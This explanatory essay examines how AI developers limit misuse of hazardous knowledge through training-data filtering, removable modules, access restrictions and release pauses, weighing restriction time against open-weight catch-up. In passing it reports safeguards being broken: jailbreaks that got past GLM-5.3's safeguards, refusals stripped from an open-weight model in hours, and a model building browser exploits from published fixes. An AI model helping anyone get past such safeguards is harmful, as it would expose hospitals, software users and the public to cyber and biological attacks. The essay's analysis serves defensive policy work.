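Gradient routing also makes it easier to give only vetted customers access to hazardous knowledge. A developer that filters virology out of its training data has to train a second model for customers who need it, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. With gradient routing, the developer can train one model, keep the full version for vetted laboratories, and delete the part that holds virology knowledge from the version everyone else uses.

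Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well. A simpler approach, which adds small removable sets of weights to a model trained on filtered data, did about as well in the main tests but worse when several sets were active together.

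The modules also removed more than filtering did when Roland and colleagues deleted half of the labels. They chose those labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as papers in a particular language. Roland and colleagues describe the effect of such systematic errors as an open question.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further its performance on a removed subject fell behind that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with filtering. These results are encouraging, but they only measure performance relative to unfiltered models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and a criminal would care about that absolute ability.

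### How much retraining restores the knowledge

Studies of filtering disagree enormously about how much text it takes to undo.

| Study and subject removed | Weights in the model | How the researchers measured recovery | Retraining text | Share of original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Scores on quiz questions | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
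| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | Predicting biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million tokens | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, too little text to teach a model medicine. The choice of test probably explains much of the result. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages, then measured how well the models predicted medical research papers. A little training on such papers could teach a model their style and common phrases, which would improve its predictions without teaching it many facts. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing, so their models had less to gain from learning a new style.

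The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the training settings that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their attacks. A more careful attacker might therefore have done better against the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which acknowledges that other attacks could be stronger.

Shilov and colleagues came closest to removing the knowledge. Their original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, and undoing the strictest filter or the selective masking took 92 million, about two-thirds as much. Restoring the knowledge was therefore not much easier than teaching it the first time. Undoing RMU unlearning took only 13 million tokens.

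Filtering's advantage over unlearning also seems to depend heavily on the filter. Rathi and Radford found that restoring a model's medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, but 13 times as much after their strongest token filtering. In AISI's tests of open-weight protein models, filtering was selective but not necessarily durable, which is another reason not to assume that 10,000 steps is typical.

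### Filtering in released models

OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to the model card, it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for the earlier model GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

The worst-case version of gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. OpenAI didn't publish results for an unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to filtering and how much to the limits of the model's general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other leading developers also mentioned filtering, but that none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect.

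Removable modules are further from use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied them to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Looking up or working out what is missing

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone gives it that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well. Models with Circuit Breaking did badly even with the passage, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

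O'Brien and colleagues argue that search adds little danger, because a person who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves. This is less true for a novice, because a filtered model keeps the general skills needed to find the relevant paper among thousands, explain its jargon and help apply it to a problem. The developer of a hosted model can at least control its search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

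A capable model might also work out some of what the developer withheld. Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could become less effective in very capable models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from examples in search results. They point out that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason its way to a missing fact will write much more about it than one that remembers it, which gives classifiers more chances to detect it.

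How much a model can work out depends on the kind of knowledge. It may be able to derive a calculation from general chemistry, but it can't deduce the result of an unpredictable laboratory experiment, however well it reasons. It could still suggest an experiment for somebody to run.

### What lawful users lose

A strict filter also removes harmless material. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Much of the rest would be ordinary biology and medicine, because those subjects most closely resemble the hazardous material.

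General averages can hide this loss, as they did with unlearning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the prediction error on answers to questions rose by 1.27 for medicine, the subject they were trying to remove, by 0.44 for biology, and by only 0.03 for general subjects. Chen and colleagues also found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage to knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology.

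Vetted researchers could instead use a model trained on the complete data. A hospital or university could also train an open-weight model on the missing material, but anyone else could do the same.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than virology

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explains why filtering suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology, even though other researchers had found that removing toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. A model needs specific knowledge to answer a question about an unusual virus, but it can be rude, or try to help with a crime, using words it learned from harmless text.

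Offensive cybersecurity depends heavily on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does and think of an input that the program's author didn't expect. A programmer does the same when fixing an ordinary bug. A developer could remove hacking manuals and published attack code, but the model would still learn about flaws from bug reports, security updates and millions of examples of code before and after a repair. Removing all of those would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

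This would help explain why extra training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss in OpenAI's worst-case test. If adding specialist material makes little difference, leaving it out may not matter much either.

A model can fill gaps in its knowledge of hacking more easily than gaps in its knowledge of virology. It can run an attack on a test computer, read the error message and try again within seconds. Filling a gap in virology may take weeks of laboratory work, which someone has to do for it.

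Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge about as well as filtering would have. But they measured how well the model predicted text about the subject, and a model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to find a flaw in a program. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests didn't cover practical tasks, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

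The division between the two subjects isn't absolute. Filtering would probably leave in place general skills such as planning an experiment and working out why it failed, and WMDP mostly tests facts rather than these skills. In cybersecurity, an attack on a power station may depend on obscure details of its control equipment, which a developer could filter out much as it would facts about a pathogen. That would make some specialised attacks harder, but the model could still look for flaws in any program whose code it could read.

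## How long a restriction must last, and when only removal is enough

A model that can fix ordinary bugs can probably find security flaws too. A developer that can't leave a skill like this out of training has to restrict it, but the restriction doesn't have to last forever. People stop needing it once defenders can cope with attackers having the capability, and it stops doing any good once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. If defenders will be ready in *D* months and the capability will be freely available in *F* months, the restriction has to hold for:

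min(D, F)

Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. The hospitals need nine months to fix those flaws, but in six months anyone will be able to download an equally good model. The developer has to keep its restriction working for those six months. After that, the restriction no longer protects the hospitals, and they remain exposed for three more months, which the developer can't prevent. If the hospitals could fix the flaws in four months, the developer could lift the restriction then. A restriction can therefore last as long as it needs to and still leave people exposed if the defenders are slow.

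### The same output, before and after

Anthropic's Log4Shell example also shows how a restriction can stop being useful. Preventing a model from revealing that flaw would have been extremely valuable in December 2021 but would achieve nothing today. The model's output would be the same at both times, and Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in the baseline.

Anthropic sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix security flaws that other widely available models can also find. Security professionals have long held that defenders gain more than attackers from a responsibly published flaw. A restriction that no longer serves its purpose therefore does some harm, because it still blocks defenders.

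Log4Shell is an easy case because every security scanner now detects it, which helps defenders as much as attackers. But if a free model could find a flaw that nobody had repaired, restricting another model from finding it would be just as pointless, and the flaw would still be dangerous.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For the most advanced hosted models, *F* depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In its December 2025 report, AISI used outside data to put the gap at four to eight months. In July 2026 it published its own measurements for cyberattacks, based partly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a figure for general ability in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7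 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's figure for cyberattacks. The newest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
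| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure for cyberattacks is lower than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro; the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

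AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But long attacks are closer to what a criminal would attempt, so the longer gap may be more relevant.

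Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities the models have. The gap could also grow after a sudden advance. AISI says its July result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

When an open-weight model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28.

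### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have a chance to prepare.

Toner distinguishes between controlling whichever models are most advanced at a given time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, so a government can keep track of who builds them. But building a model with a fixed ability gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

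She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that this difficulty made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, though they still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

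Toner concludes that trying to contain a dangerous ability indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. She would rather delay its spread a little and use the time to improve the security of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would also help, because defenders could start before the first capable model exists. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controlling the spread of AI gets less feasible as more companies develop it, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes new duties for developers and also asks governments to invest in making society more resilient.

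The most serious objection, which Toner accepts, is that the buffer may be far too short. If a new type of vaccine takes three years to develop and the buffer is six months, even a perfect restriction covers only a sixth of that time. A newly discovered technique might also suddenly make existing open-weight models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because nobody can recall those models.

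Others reply that defenders don't need a buffer, because they will always have a newer model than the attackers. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. But a model that designs a good vaccine doesn't manufacture or distribute it, so a better model shortens only part of the wait.

Mythos Preview is a real example. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders Anthropic had vetted used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

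GLM-5.3 may not be as good as Mythos Preview. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic is also one of Z.ai's competitors. But Epoch AI's researchers found separately that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed.

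So the vetted defenders had a useful head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair, and attackers can use a published repair to work out where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues recommend getting repairs to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each attack. Hospital equipment and factory controls usually get updates much less often than browsers, so *D* for them could be much longer than the time needed to find their flaws.

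### Thirty exposed days

Few restrictions hold without interruption. Suppose a restriction must last six months, someone breaks it once a month, and the developer takes five days to repair each break. Attackers then have access for 6 × 5 = 30 days out of about 183, or 16% of the time.

For many kinds of harm, this is tolerable. If criminals with unrestricted access would steal $1 million a day, they would steal $183 million over the six months without the restriction and $30 million with it. Banks can refund some of the victims, and the developer can learn from each break. A restriction that prevents 84% of the losses is still worth having.

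Suppose that a single successful use could start an epidemic. If attackers have an independent 1% chance of succeeding during each break, their chance of succeeding at least once in six breaks is about 6%. At 5% per break, it is about 26%. The restriction may still have made the danger far smaller than it would be with open access, but improving the classifier afterwards can't undo an epidemic.

Thirty days may also be too optimistic, because the five days per break run only from discovery to repair, and attackers may have been using the break before it was discovered. If each break goes unnoticed for two weeks, the total is 6 × 19 = 114 days, well over half the period. An attacker who has already prepared the equipment and needs only a few answers can also wait for the next break, which in this example is at most about 25 days away.

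How much a break matters depends on how long the attacker needs help and whether the harm is reversible. A novice making a biological weapon would probably need help for longer than a hacker, but most victims of a cyberattack can eventually restore their systems.

| | Attacker needs weeks of help | One short break is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can recover | A restriction works well, even with regular breaks | Some losses follow each break, but a restriction prevents most of them |
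| Victims can't recover | A restriction works only if the developer finds and repairs every break quickly | A single break may be too many |

Some cyberattacks belong in the bottom row, because shutting down a hospital's systems could kill patients. A biological weapon could belong in the bottom right if an AI model helped an expert with the one step they couldn't manage alone.

### When a restriction can't be enough

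Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't repair a break in the restrictions. If someone removes the refusals on the second day, the hazardous capabilities are exposed for about 181 days of a six-month period, instead of five if the developer could repair the break. Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals took about ten hours, so two days is a high estimate.

A similar problem arises if the weights are likely to be stolen, at least if the thief is someone the restriction was meant to stop. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

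A restriction is also insufficient when a single brief failure could lead to irreversible harm, as in the bottom right of the table. Developers would need a safeguard that never fails, and no testing so far suggests that they have one.

In the remaining case, no defence against the danger is in prospect, so *D* has no end date. Take the restriction that attackers break once a month, with a 1% chance of causing disaster each time. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6% over six months, but about 70% over ten years, after 120 breaks. In practice, other developers would probably release a similar model long before then, and the restriction would stop making a difference even though people were no safer.

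In any of these cases, the developer needs the dangerous capability to be absent from whatever attackers can reach. This helps only if attackers can't already get the capability elsewhere, for example by downloading an older model that has it.

### The alternatives and what they cost

One option is to remove the capability. This is most promising for specific facts, such as details about an unusual pathogen, because leaving them out of the training data can make them much harder to restore than unlearning does. Removal also suits open-weight models, because it is the only protection that is part of the weights and doesn't depend on the model refusing. The developer would still have to test how much retraining would restore the capability.

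It may be impossible to remove general skills such as reading code, which a model needs for ordinary programming as well as hacking. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the same problem in biology, where the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop. A developer could leave out facts about particular viruses, but a model that couldn't plan experiments at all wouldn't be much use for finding drugs.

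A developer can instead keep the capability and restrict the whole model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders can then use the capability during the buffer, and the developer has far fewer accounts to monitor. But a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as a large company does and be less likely to get it. Vetting also doesn't prevent misuse by someone who steals the weights.

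The last option is not to release the model. The public can't misuse an unreleased model, but someone can still steal it. If theft is likely and the harm would be irreversible, the developer may have to avoid training the model at all. That gives up all of the model's benefits, and a competitor may train a similar one anyway.

Leading developers have disagreed about when this is necessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

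### Whether hiding a capability is good enough

Critics argue that guardrails only hide a capability, and research on how refusal training changes a model's weights largely supports this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Hosted models refuse far more, but skilled testers have still broken their safeguards.

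Developers reply that a model can have a capability that is still very hard to misuse. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. He accepts that the risk can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. In return, he expects extraordinary benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. Anthropic combines refusal training and classifiers with access controls and later monitoring, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

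If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. Real layers aren't independent, because the same disguised request may get past both the model and the classifier, but imperfect layers can still be useful. If a capability would help a criminal for only six months, blocking access for those six months works as well as removing it.

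The critics are right about open-weight models and about any danger that would last for decades. The developers have the better argument for hosted models and recoverable harms, if they find breaks quickly and keep the weights secure. The disagreement is hardest to resolve for rare, irreversible harms from hosted models. Even if the risk from each attacker is "very small", the total risk from thousands of attackers over several years might not be, and nobody has measured it well enough to say.

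### Anthropic's pause on new releases

By late November 2026, Anthropic had decided that its own restrictions weren't good enough for its next models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve the classifiers that screen for misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the broader aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with the pace of development.

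This pause is separate from the six-week training delay. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic's stated reason for pausing the release was that a more capable model needs a better classifier. This makes sense because attackers would gain more each time they broke the classifier. The reason is also consistent with Anthropic's general view that restrictions can work, since the company didn't say that the public should never have these models or that it needed to remove their capabilities.

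Still, in November Anthropic accepted the kind of delay it had avoided in June, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked instead of waiting for a better classifier.

How much the pause helps depends partly on Anthropic's competitors. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so another company could soon offer the public a model with similar capabilities. If that model's safeguards were weaker than the ones Anthropic was waiting to improve, attackers would use it instead.
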